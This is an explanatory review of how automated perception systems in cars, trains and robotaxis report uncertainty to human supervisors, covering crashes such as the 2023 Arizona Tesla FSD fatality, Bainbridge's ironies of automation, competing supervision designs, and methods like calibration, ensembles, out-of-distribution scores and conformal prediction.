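# Communicating uncertainty from automated perception to human supervisors, and the loss of human anomaly detection

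## What a perception system can report and what a supervisor does with it

Cars, trains, ships and robots increasingly carry perception systems made up of sensors, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and software that turns the sensors' raw signals into a description of the surroundings. In most of these machines, a person is still partly responsible for the result. This supervisor, who may be at the wheel, in a train cab or at a screen in another state, watches, corrects or advises a system that does most of the routine work.

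Perception systems make mistakes, so engineers try to have them report when a mistake is likely. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this uncertainty communication. It matters most for anomalies, which are objects, events or conditions that the system wasn't built or trained to handle, or that are abnormal for the setting. Examples include a mattress on a motorway and a person standing in the fast lane. Someone who does all the driving has to watch the road and may notice anomalies without trying. When software does the driving, that person may stop watching the road and no longer notice them. How far the system's warnings can make up for that loss depends on both the software and the people supervising it.

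### A car and a driver facing the same sun

Just after 5 p.m. in late November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that, according to police, the Tesla driver was not charged because the sun was in the driver's eyes. The first two vehicles had also crashed in the glare, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

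The Tesla was running Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives the car while the driver supervises. FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating this crash and eight others in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to detect that its view was poor, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The finding covers the crashes as a group, so it does not establish which failure occurred in Arizona.

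### From the sensor to the brake pedal

For a warning to have prevented a crash like this one, a series of steps had to succeed, some in the software and some in the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, is a useful guide to the software steps because the agency asked for the duration of each one separately.

The series begins when the sensor degrades, which can happen without it breaking. Low sun drives part of a camera's image to maximum brightness, and objects there lose their outlines. Exposure compensation can correct some of this, just as wipers can clear rain, and NHTSA uses "reduced visibility" only for what the vehicle cannot clear. Fog droplets scatter lidar pulses, as Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues note in *Automation Transparency*, a driving-simulator study. An overexposed camera still delivers images at the usual rate, and the software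 still processes them.

Next the software has to estimate how reliable its own output is. The part that recognises objects usually attaches a confidence number to each thing it reports, and separate degradation detection software checks whether the sensors' view is still clear enough. An object detector gives a confidence only for objects it has found, so a pedestrian it misses gets no number. Degradation detection should cover that gap, but it can also be wrong. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train and test this software, and how often it had been right and wrong, as one would ask about any trained classifier. A perception error that the system does not flag is called a silent failure.

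The estimate then has to cross a threshold, chosen by the manufacturer, before the software alerts the driver. There may be another threshold for handing back control. If the estimate moves in the right direction but doesn't reach a threshold, the driver gets no visible or audible signal.

Past the threshold, the car alerts the driver with a message, a sound, a vibration or some combination. Designers can make the alert easy or hard to miss. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, drivers notice the alert only if they happen to look at the screen.

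The driver then has to notice the signal. Kunze and colleagues, drawing on psychology, describe two ways this can happen. The driver may look at the display on purpose, guided by goals and expectations, or a sudden change may draw their eyes to it. Trust affects deliberate checking, since a driver who expects no trouble has little reason to look. Whether a change draws the driver's eyes depends on how much the signal stands out.

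A driver who notices a message still has to work out what it means for the road ahead, and may have only a few words to go on. A person can misunderstand even when answering is their only task. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026 and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The software had sent the right question at the right moment, but the worker replied "No", even though the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus. Nobody was hit.

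A driver who understands that the software is impaired must still decide that it is their job to step in. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the software, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A better alert might make drivers aware of the impairment, but whether they know they are responsible depends more on what they believe about the product before they set off.

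Last, the driver has to act, and there has to be time. In the simulator study by Kunze and colleagues the car issued a takeover request, a signal asking the person on board to resume control, seven seconds before a collision. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, seven seconds is 210 metres. Every earlier delay comes out of the same budget:

time to recognise the problem + time to issue the alert + time for the driver to respond < distance to the hazard ÷ speed

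If the software needs three of the seven seconds to detect that glare has impaired the camera, the driver has four left for everything else, so even a correct warning can come too late to be useful.

The seven steps from the software's estimate to the driver's action happen in series. If each worked 95% of the time, given that the previous ones had worked, the whole sequence would work about 70% of the time (0.95 to the seventh power). The 95% is invented, but the calculation shows why good performance at any one step is weak evidence that the whole sequence will work. A driver who is watching the road can bypass the sequence by seeing the hazard, or the glare, and braking without help from the software, though in Arizona the sun hindered that too.

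### What the confidence number means

Confidence is only a number that a model computes. Whether it deserves belief depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, each with a confidence of 0.9. If about 900 of them are really pedestrians, the detector is well calibrated at that level. If only 700 are, it is overconfident. In symbols, perfect calibration means

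P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p.

The equation describes an average over a dataset, so it can hold for a year of mixed driving and still fail badly in the small share of that driving that faces a low sun. A supervisor also needs the confidence to fall when the risk of error rises. A model that gave every output a confidence of 0.9 and was right nine times in ten would satisfy the equation, but it would not help the supervisor find the one output in ten that was wrong.

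Kunze and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean the match between a user's trust in the automation and what the automation can do. Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its user's trust can be badly calibrated, for instance if the user never looks at the display.

The source of uncertainty affects what anyone can do about it. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how pedestrians read signals from automated cars, separates noise in the incoming data from imperfections in the model. Statisticians make a closely related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

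Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data. In a washed-out patch of a camera image, the same pixels could come from an empty lane or a person in a pale coat. Further training cannot recover an outline that the sensor did not record. A second sensor of a different type might capture it, as might the same camera once the angle of the sun has changed.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A sharp, well-lit picture of a lorry lying on its side across two lanes contains all the information needed to identify it, but a model whose training data contained no overturned lorries will not have learned what one looks like. Such a picture is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. More training examples help reduce this kind of uncertainty. However, a model can return a high confidence for a kind of input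 that was absent from its training data, and the methods for preventing this are only partly successful.

Glare destroys information, and a model trained on few images of glare may also misinterpret what remains. NHTSA's questions to Tesla cover both problems. The agency asked at what distance the sensors can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, which bears on what the data can contain. It also asked how many images of such conditions the training set held, which bears on what the model could have learned.

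Uncertainty of either kind does not by itself mean that something has broken. Luo and colleagues point out that a car reporting low confidence may be working as it should. The worrying case is a car that should report low confidence but does not.

### Who is supervising

What a warning has to achieve depends on what the person was doing before it came. For road vehicles, the standard vocabulary comes from the engineers' association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Three of them matter most for supervision.

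At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road constantly and stays ready to correct it at any moment. Supervised FSD is a Level 2 system. Warnings at this level are an extra, because the design relies on the driver to notice problems without them.

At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the person becomes a "fallback-ready user" who may look away from the road but must take over when the system requests it. The system may make this request because of a fault or because the car is leaving its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers designed the automation. If the user does not respond, the car may take a last-resort action such as stopping in its lane. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the handover at Level 3 has to give an inattentive driver some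 time to get ready. Level 3 therefore depends more on the software's self-assessment than Level 2 does, because a person who is reading a book, as Level 3 permits, has no other way of learning that the camera can no longer detect the road.

At Level 4, high driving automation, the vehicle must handle its own failures within its design domain and bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody on board has to take over. A person elsewhere may still provide remote assistance, giving the driverless vehicle information or advice without steering it, as the Waymo worker did when answering the question about the school bus. The remote assistant may know only what the vehicle sends about the scene, and may first hear of it when the vehicle requests help.

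Railways have a separate scale, the grades of automation (GoA). At GoA1 a driver drives the train, with automatic protection against speeding and passing stop signals. At GoA2 the train runs itself between stations while a driver watches from the cab. At GoA3 an attendant is on board but doesn't drive, and at GoA4 the train needs no staff on board. The GoA2 driver is in much the same position as the Level 2 motorist, though obstacles are rarer on railway tracks. At GoA4 the supervisor is a control room operator who often oversees many trains.

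All these categories describe intended roles. SAE International gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on, and who still has the role of driver. The levels therefore describe what designers expect people to do, so finding out what people actually do requires observation.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The software and the supervisor are both detectors, and the same terms describe how each performs. A response to a real problem is a hit, a failure to respond to one is a miss, and a response when there is no problem is a false alarm. The fourth outcome, not responding when there is no problem, is by far the most common and attracts the least attention. Moving a warning threshold trades misses against false alarms, so a more sensitive setting catches more real problems but also interrupts more drivers unnecessarily.

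What counts as a miss depends on what the detector is supposed to find. A miss in perception is a failure to detect a pedestrian, while a miss in self-assessment is a failure to recognise that the camera can no longer detect pedestrians. A silent failure may involve both.

In any real perception failure, the software either flags the problem or doesn't, and the person either notices it or doesn't, which gives four combinations. "Notices" here means detecting the problem directly, without the warning.

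| | Person notices | Person does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine flags** | The warning repeats what the person knows. | The warning is the person's only cue, and the outcome depends on how they respond to it. |
| **Machine does not flag** | The person catches a silent failure, for example by braking for a stopped car that the software has lost. | Nobody catches the failure, and luck decides the outcome. |

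Motor1's *'The Entire Windshield is Blocked and Blinded'* gives an everyday example of the top left cell. A Cybertruck owner driving slowly through a snowstorm got a message that several cameras were "blocked or blinded", and remarked that the whole windscreen was too. The message was accurate but gave him no new information. Warnings are useful in the top right cell, and human watchfulness is useful in the bottom left.

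The number of failures in the last cell depends on how much the two detectors' misses overlap, as well as on how good each detector is. Suppose the software flags 80 of every 100 failures and the driver, unaided, would notice 70 of the same 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 6 (20% of 30%). If the driver misses everything that the software misses, both will miss 20, and the driver will catch no silent failures. These numbers are also invented, but low sun is a real condition that can make both miss the same failures. Automation may also increase the number that both miss if it makes the driver less watchful, whether through complacency (checking a system less than its error rate warrants) or through the vigilance decrement (the decline in spotting rare signals as a watch goes on).

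Better displays can do little about the bottom row of the table. A display can show only what the software has computed, so it can warn the supervisor only if the software has detected some sign of trouble, such as an image that is too bright, two sensors that disagree, or a drop in confidence. If the software mistakes the white side of a lorry for bright sky and assigns that reading a high confidence, even an excellent display will show high confidence.

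Experiments on displays can hide this limit because the experimenters usually supply the uncertainty themselves. Kunze and colleagues showed drivers an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. The simulator's visibility setting determined the rate, so it was always correct. Luo and colleagues displayed "90%" or "20%" on the front of a virtual car, and they state that the figures did not come from a real model. Such studies can establish how people respond to an accurate signal. On a real road, the heartbeat would depend on the car's estimate of the fog, and it would stay at 50 beats a minute during a silent failure.

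## Four views on who should catch what the machine misses

Researchers and companies disagree about what should catch the failures that perception software doesn't flag. Some want to continuously show the supervisor how reliable the system currently is. Robotaxi companies let the vehicle drive itself and request human help only when its software's confidence is low. A group at Delft would leave the person driving and keep the machine as a backup. Others would give people no part in safety and rely on extra sensors and monitoring software. All four address a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, when the automation in question was mostly in industrial plants and aircraft.

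### Bainbridge's problem

Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot automate. These are usually checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator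 responding to an alarm has no time to do this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more into account than a person can. Automation may also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

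Bainbridge remarked in brackets that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at to control the process, though they may be poor at noticing changes in others. This resembles incidental detection, which means noticing something wrong while doing another task, without being assigned to look for it. If operators notice odd behaviour as a by-product of controlling the process, automating the control also removes this detection, and a designer may not realise it. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

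The remedy the paper recommends depends on factors such as how quickly failures develop and how much it costs to stop. A plant that can shut down cheaply should do so automatically, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised. All four views can therefore claim some support from Bainbridge.

### Show the supervisor how reliable the system is

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, accepted much of this analysis but blamed missing feedback rather than automation itself. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before it recovered. Norman then imagined a first officer flying the same plane by hand. In both cases, someone or something other than the captain is flying. But the first officer would probably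 have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the cause. An autopilot that gave the same kind of information could have kept them just as well informed.

Kunze and colleagues apply this reasoning to cars. They blame excessive trust in automation mainly on the design of the interaction, particularly its opacity, rather than on the people who trust it. In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) warn that drivers may misuse a system they falsely believe is infallible. Their display showed a schematic uncertain face on the instrument panel in unclear situations. Helldin and colleagues tried a row of seven bars the same year.

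Kunze and colleagues draw on earlier research on trust to explain why a display should show uncertainty continuously instead of only sounding an alarm at the critical moment. A driver's trust should be well calibrated overall, but it should also rise and fall as the automation's ability changes, a property called resolution. A driver who hears nothing before a takeover request can't tell an easy stretch of road from one that the software is barely managing. A display with several levels might make the difference visible. Trust should also be specific to each function. Jansen, Colley and colleagues, at Ulm University, study uncertainty displays that cover pedestrian detection, vehicle recognition and the prediction of what pedestrians intend to do.

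Better-matched trust should then direct the driver's attention, and attention should produce situation awareness, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's term for perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that as automation increases and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it are less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. A machine-learning system may also change, making what users have learned about its limits out of date. Because drivers have no time to read explanations on the move, Endsley wants interfaces that show in real time what the system perceives, what it predicts, how well it can cope and how confident it is.

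On this view, success would show in the supervisor's behaviour. Before their experiment, Kunze and colleagues predicted that drivers with the display would adapt their gaze and their work on a side task to the fog, know more about the scene and take over more safely. They also predicted that the display would add to drivers' workload, because it was one more thing to monitor.

Supporters of transparency disagree about how much information a busy person can use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for military settings, reports that some expect real-time displays to matter more as systems learn and change. Others think people under pressure will be too overloaded to use them, and would provide the information in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. Endsley concedes that even effective transparency may fail when a person relies on the system and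 attends to something else. Norman conceded that a programmer could easily make an autopilot report one known problem, such as growing compensation for a weak engine, but that nobody knew how to make it report unforeseen problems, which would require it to monitor its own monitoring.

### Ask a person only when the software is unsure

Robotaxi companies do not have people watch each car continuously. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens the company's remote workers to a "phone-a-friend" option. A car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, for example, might send a worker a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The worker can look at live camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. Meanwhile the software keeps using its own information, and the situation may resolve itself before an answer arrives. In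 the hardest cases the worker can propose a path, which the software evaluates before using.

Waymo insists that these workers are not there to watch for problems. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout. In a letter to a US senator, quoted in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company said that staff "are not passively monitoring" vehicles to identify when they should intervene. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the arrangement by comparing it to air traffic control, since the workers clear up ambiguities without steering. The comparison is accurate about who has control, but air traffic controllers also watch their aircraft and can spot a problem that no pilot has reported, a duty Waymo's staff do not have.

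Bainbridge's own argument is a good case for this approach. If people can't watch a quiet display for long, it makes sense not to ask them to. A worker who receives a question already knows that something needs attention. Bainbridge also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had no time pressure, and a car that can wait safely at some roadworks gives them time. The approach also needs few workers. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. The obvious weakness is that the worker hasn't seen what led up to each scene, though rewinding the video restores some of the context.

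Waymo expects its cars to need less help as the software improves. A drop in requests for help could mean that the software is resolving more situations correctly, or that it more often fails to flag uncertain ones. Telling these apart requires a count of the errors that cars make without requesting help. Outsiders don't even have the number of requests. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven companies the senator wrote to refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

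### Leave the person driving

Another way out of Bainbridge's problem is to swap the roles, so that the person drives and the computer steps in during lapses. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* because they think people are probably inadequate supervisors of Level 2 cars. Drivers overestimate what the cars can do, and their behaviour and preferences don't fit the instruction to keep watching. Even those who want to comply have limited vigilance. The Delft group also reasons that attentive driving is probably more common than distracted driving, so covering the lapses is more sensible than replacing the driver all the time.

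In their design a camera tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the automation steers the car to the centre of the lane and gradually slows it. A more selective version does this only if the car is also about to leave the road or hit something. The selective version is meant to preserve trust, since drivers may come to resent a system that intervenes when they feel in control, even if it has measured their gaze correctly.

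The group also proposes hiding the backup from drivers, who may look away more often if they know that the car will rescue them. Kunze and colleagues are also worried about overreliance, but they recommend nearly the reverse, telling drivers more about the automation so that they rely on it sensibly. The backup may be hard to hide, though, because a driver whose car slows down at every long glance at a phone will probably work out why.

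Bainbridge suggested a modest version of the same idea, letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers dismissed this, they would have to pay for simulator practice. Drivers could gain more from manual control, because steering keeps their eyes on the road.

The Delft group would consider the design successful if drivers looked away less and responded to more hazards than they do when supervising, and also found the system acceptable. Acceptance is hard to achieve because people buy automated driving partly to do less driving, and a backup gives them little rest. The design also doesn't help when a robotaxi has no one inside.

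Norman's position is partly similar. In his 1989 paper, he says that automation has an intermediate level of intelligence, enough to take over but not enough to handle every abnormality, and that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. A backup system is one way to take the first option. In a later essay, he recalls arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent.

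### Do not rely on a person

After a test-track experiment, Volvo researchers Victor, Tivesten and colleagues presented a similar choice in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They concluded that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver leads and the car assists. The second option resembles the Delft proposal, while the first removes the driver from the safety argument. They reasoned that engagement depends on understanding the need to act, and that a driver can have eyes on the obstacle and hands on the wheel without understanding that need. If they are right, a camera that checks the driver's gaze can't establish that the driver will step in.

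Bainbridge had taken an equally strict position on very fast failures. When a process goes wrong within a few seconds and without warning, even a well-informed operator can't help, so the response has to be automatic, whatever the investment. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A car that meets an undetected obstacle at motorway speed is close to this case.

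The job of catching misses then falls to other machinery, such as sensors that work on different physical principles and software that compares their outputs and stops the vehicle when they disagree. The attraction is partly arithmetical, although two sensors, like a driver and the software, may miss the same things:

P(both sensors miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one in 10,000, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in human supervisors. But if the radar also misses half of the obstacles that the camera misses, both will miss one in 200, or 50 times as many. Software that compares the sensors can also fail, which again raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm is broken.

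Robotaxi companies take this view, but their vehicles also ask people for help. All seven told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Several companies added that their cars can often bring themselves to a safe state, typically at the side of the road, if they can't reach the remote staff in time. On this account, the remote worker helps a stuck car get moving and the car keeps itself safe, so a wrong or missing answer should only delay the passenger.

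Markey's office doubted the assurance because a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a worker gave the wrong answer. The software can plausibly reject some wrong answers, but if it could recognise all of them, it would not need to ask. A proposed path through a parked lorry, for instance, contradicts the lidar data, but a mistaken "No" about a bus's signals may not contradict anything the software has already determined. The companies' claim is therefore more believable for advice about where there is room to drive than for advice about what a scene means.

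### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement disappears once we specify the machine. A robotaxi can often stop and wait, an aircraft can't, and a private car usually has a licensed driver in it anyway. But even for a single machine, the four views depend on different answers to the same factual questions.

| Question | Show reliability | Ask when unsure | Person drives | No reliance on a person |
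|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the machine detect its own failures?** | Yes, by degrees and in good time | Yes, with very few silent failures | Not always, but it must detect driver inattention | Yes, almost always, using independent sensors |
| **Do people catch different things?** | Yes, once a signal makes them look | Yes, from video and on request | Yes, without a prompt | No, or too rarely to matter |
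| **Does that ability survive automation?** | Yes, with a good display | Yes, among remote staff | No, so the person must keep driving | It doesn't matter |
| **Do signals or questions change what people do?** | Yes, and in the right direction | Yes, and the answers are usually correct | Not enough to make supervision safe | Safety mustn't depend on it |

Automated systems can probably detect only some of their own failures, which would weaken some of the four views more than others. If a display is usually right, drivers may learn to relax whenever it shows low uncertainty, including when the system is failing without flagging it. Where nobody is watching, an unflagged failure goes uncorrected unless another sensor catches it. The Delft approach would be weakened least, because a person who is already driving may still see the hazard.

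One of Norman's cases supports both sides of the argument over whether people catch different things from machines. A flight engineer was feeding all three engines from one fuel tank when he noticed that the level in another was dropping. He couldn't explain it but told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. Meanwhile the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right, because the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance. Fuel was streaming from the wing. The engineer had noticed a discrepancy before he understood it, but both pilots had missed the turned wheel in front of them until he spoke. Endsley expects people to keep an advantage in novel situations because machine-learning systems lack a model of cause and effect. That judgement is about the systems of 2023 and needs retesting as they improve.

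Supervisors may miss anomalies because their attention has lapsed or because their skill has faded. A display might restore attention, which can lapse within an hour, but it won't restore skill, which fades over a longer period. Remote staff may keep their skill if they drive their own cars. Waymo requires them to hold a driving licence, but a licence doesn't show how much they drive.

Kunze and colleagues expect a display of uncertainty to improve trust, which improves attention and then awareness. Victor and colleagues instead place the critical failure after attention, when a driver looks at an obstacle but doesn't grasp that the car won't deal with it. If they are right, a plain message that the driver must brake would help more than a more precise display of uncertainty. Asking a remote worker a question raises a different problem, because it directs attention to one feature of the scene.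 A worker who is asked whether a bus has its signals on may answer correctly and never mention the child across the road.

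## Can a perception system tell when it is wrong?

All four views depend partly on how many of its own failures perception software can detect. Some detection methods use a number the network has already computed. Others compare the input with the training data, with a second sensor or with general knowledge of what belongs in a street or a harbour. Each method responds to a particular symptom of error and misses errors without it.

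### Confidence scores and calibration

The cheapest signal comes from the classifier itself. For each object or pixel, a neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for every class in its training data, such as car, road or pedestrian. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and T is the temperature, normally 1. The largest p is the confidence. With logits of 4 for car, 1 for lorry and 0 for pedestrian, the confidence in "car" is 0.94.

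Because the confidence values for the known labels must add up to one, a sofa in the road has to get one of those labels. If "road" beats the others by a wide margin, the software reports high confidence that the sofa is road. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) tested this with two standard segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. The networks were trained on city streets, then tested on photographs of real obstacles of kinds missing from the training images. They labelled 60% and 69% of the obstacle pixels as drivable surface. Softmax confidence dipped only along the borders between regions, so the obstacles didn't stand out. Each network had only 200 training images, and a production system would probably do better.

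Engineers can correct general overconfidence with temperature scaling. After training, they choose the value of T that best matches confidence to accuracy on images they held back. In the example, raising T to 2 lowers the confidence in "car" from 0.94 to 0.74. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling doesn't correct any mistakes. It also applies the same T to every object, however strange.

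The usual measure of any remaining mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers group outputs of similar confidence into bins, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects at three levels of confidence. The figures are invented.

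| Confidence | Objects reported | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.06, meaning that the stated confidence is off by six percentage points on average. Replacing confidence values of 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.75 with 0.65 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the detector would still be wrong about the same 210 objects. If the detector had also missed 50 pedestrians, the ECE wouldn't change, because those pedestrians aren't among the 1,000 reports.

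*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a similar result from Kuzucu and colleagues, who used isotonic regression on foggy street images. This method fits a rising curve instead of a single temperature. It improved calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The review also cites work by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector tested on unfamiliar driving data erred mostly by missing objects. Recalibration can make the confidence scores of the remaining detections more accurate, but it can't recover the missed objects.

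### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to ask whether several networks agree. Engineers build a deep ensemble by training a handful of networks on the same data from different random starting points. Dropout sampling imitates this with a single network, which processes the same image several times with a different random set of its units switched off each time. A common measure of disagreement is

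disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads evenly over the classes and low when it favours one. If five networks all give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. This is typical of aleatoric uncertainty, for instance from a washed-out image. If some networks give 0.99 and others 0.01, each prediction is nearly certain but their average isn't, so the disagreement is large. This is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, since the training data evidently didn't settle the question.

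Five networks that all give "road" a probability of 0.99 have zero disagreement, even if the "road" is a grey mattress. This can easily happen, because the networks share their training data and usually their design. Networks trained from different starting points may disagree where the data leave a question open, but they will all make the same error if they rely on the same misleading feature, such as grey texture. Dropout samples have even more in common, since they come from one set of learned weights. Both methods also multiply the computation needed, which is a burden for a vehicle that has to process many images a second.

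### Distance from familiar data

Out-of-distribution scores measure how far an input departs from the training data. One of the simplest is the energy score, which uses the same logits as softmax:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 14, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Their energy scores differ, at −4.1 for the first set and −14.1 for the second. The higher score means weaker evidence for every known class, so an energy score can flag an object even when its softmax confidence is high. The energy score fails when an unknown object produces a strong logit for a known class.

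Other scores use the network's features, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new list x lies from the training average μ, allowing for how much the features normally vary together (Σ):

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to one of the closest stored training examples, such as the fifth closest. The bicycle-robot paper gives some reason to prefer feature-based scores to softmax. Its network bases confidence on cosine similarity, which measures how close two lists of numbers are in direction, and the similarity was clearly low at the obstacles the network had misclassified. But these scores depend on what the features capture. If the network has learned to discard whatever distinguishes an overturned lorry from a wall, the lorry's features will be close to those of walls, and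 the score won't mark it as unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar input is also an imperfect sign of error. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, point out that a detector can struggle with images much like its training data and cope well with harmless novelty. An out-of-distribution score may therefore fail to flag a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street but flag a brightly painted van that the detector recognizes correctly.

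### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a mathematical guarantee. Engineers take n labelled examples that the network didn't train on and give each a score, such as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. They choose an acceptable error rate α and let q be the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. For a new object, the software outputs every class whose score is no greater than q. With 99 examples and an error rate of 5%, q is the 95th smallest score. If that is 0.8, the output includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2, which might give "pedestrian or cyclist". The guarantee is

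P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even for a bad network, which produces larger and less useful sets. But it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Examples from dry afternoons aren't exchangeable with examples from a foggy night. Successive video frames aren't fully exchangeable either, since each resembles the one before.

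Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, as calibration does. Suppose a car encounters 10,000 objects, 200 of them against a low sun. An error rate of 5% allows about 500 errors, so the software could be wrong about all 200 and still meet its target. The set also can't contain a class that the network has never learned, and software can't compute a set for an object that it hasn't detected. Engineers can apply conformal methods to the rate of missed objects instead, but they still need calibration data that match the conditions on the road. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* criticizes the detectors it reviews on similar grounds, because their developers chose thresholds on familiar data and then used them in changed conditions, where the miss rate is not guaranteed.

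### Checks against other sensors and models

Software can also look for errors by comparing two sources of information. For example, it can project lidar points onto the camera image and flag any solid cluster of points that has no matching camera detection. This can catch an error the camera system makes with high confidence, because lidar responds to an object's surface whether or not a network can classify the object. The check doesn't catch objects that both sensors miss, and when the sensors disagree, the software has to work out which one is wrong.

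A second network can provide a weaker check using the same camera. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2, a large general-purpose segmentation model, to outline the road. The software treats low-confidence patches within the outline as possible obstacles. Another network estimates depth, and the software discards any patch at about the same depth as the road around it. This removes manhole covers and lane markings, but it would probably also remove an oil spill. Glare would affect both networks, since they use the same image.

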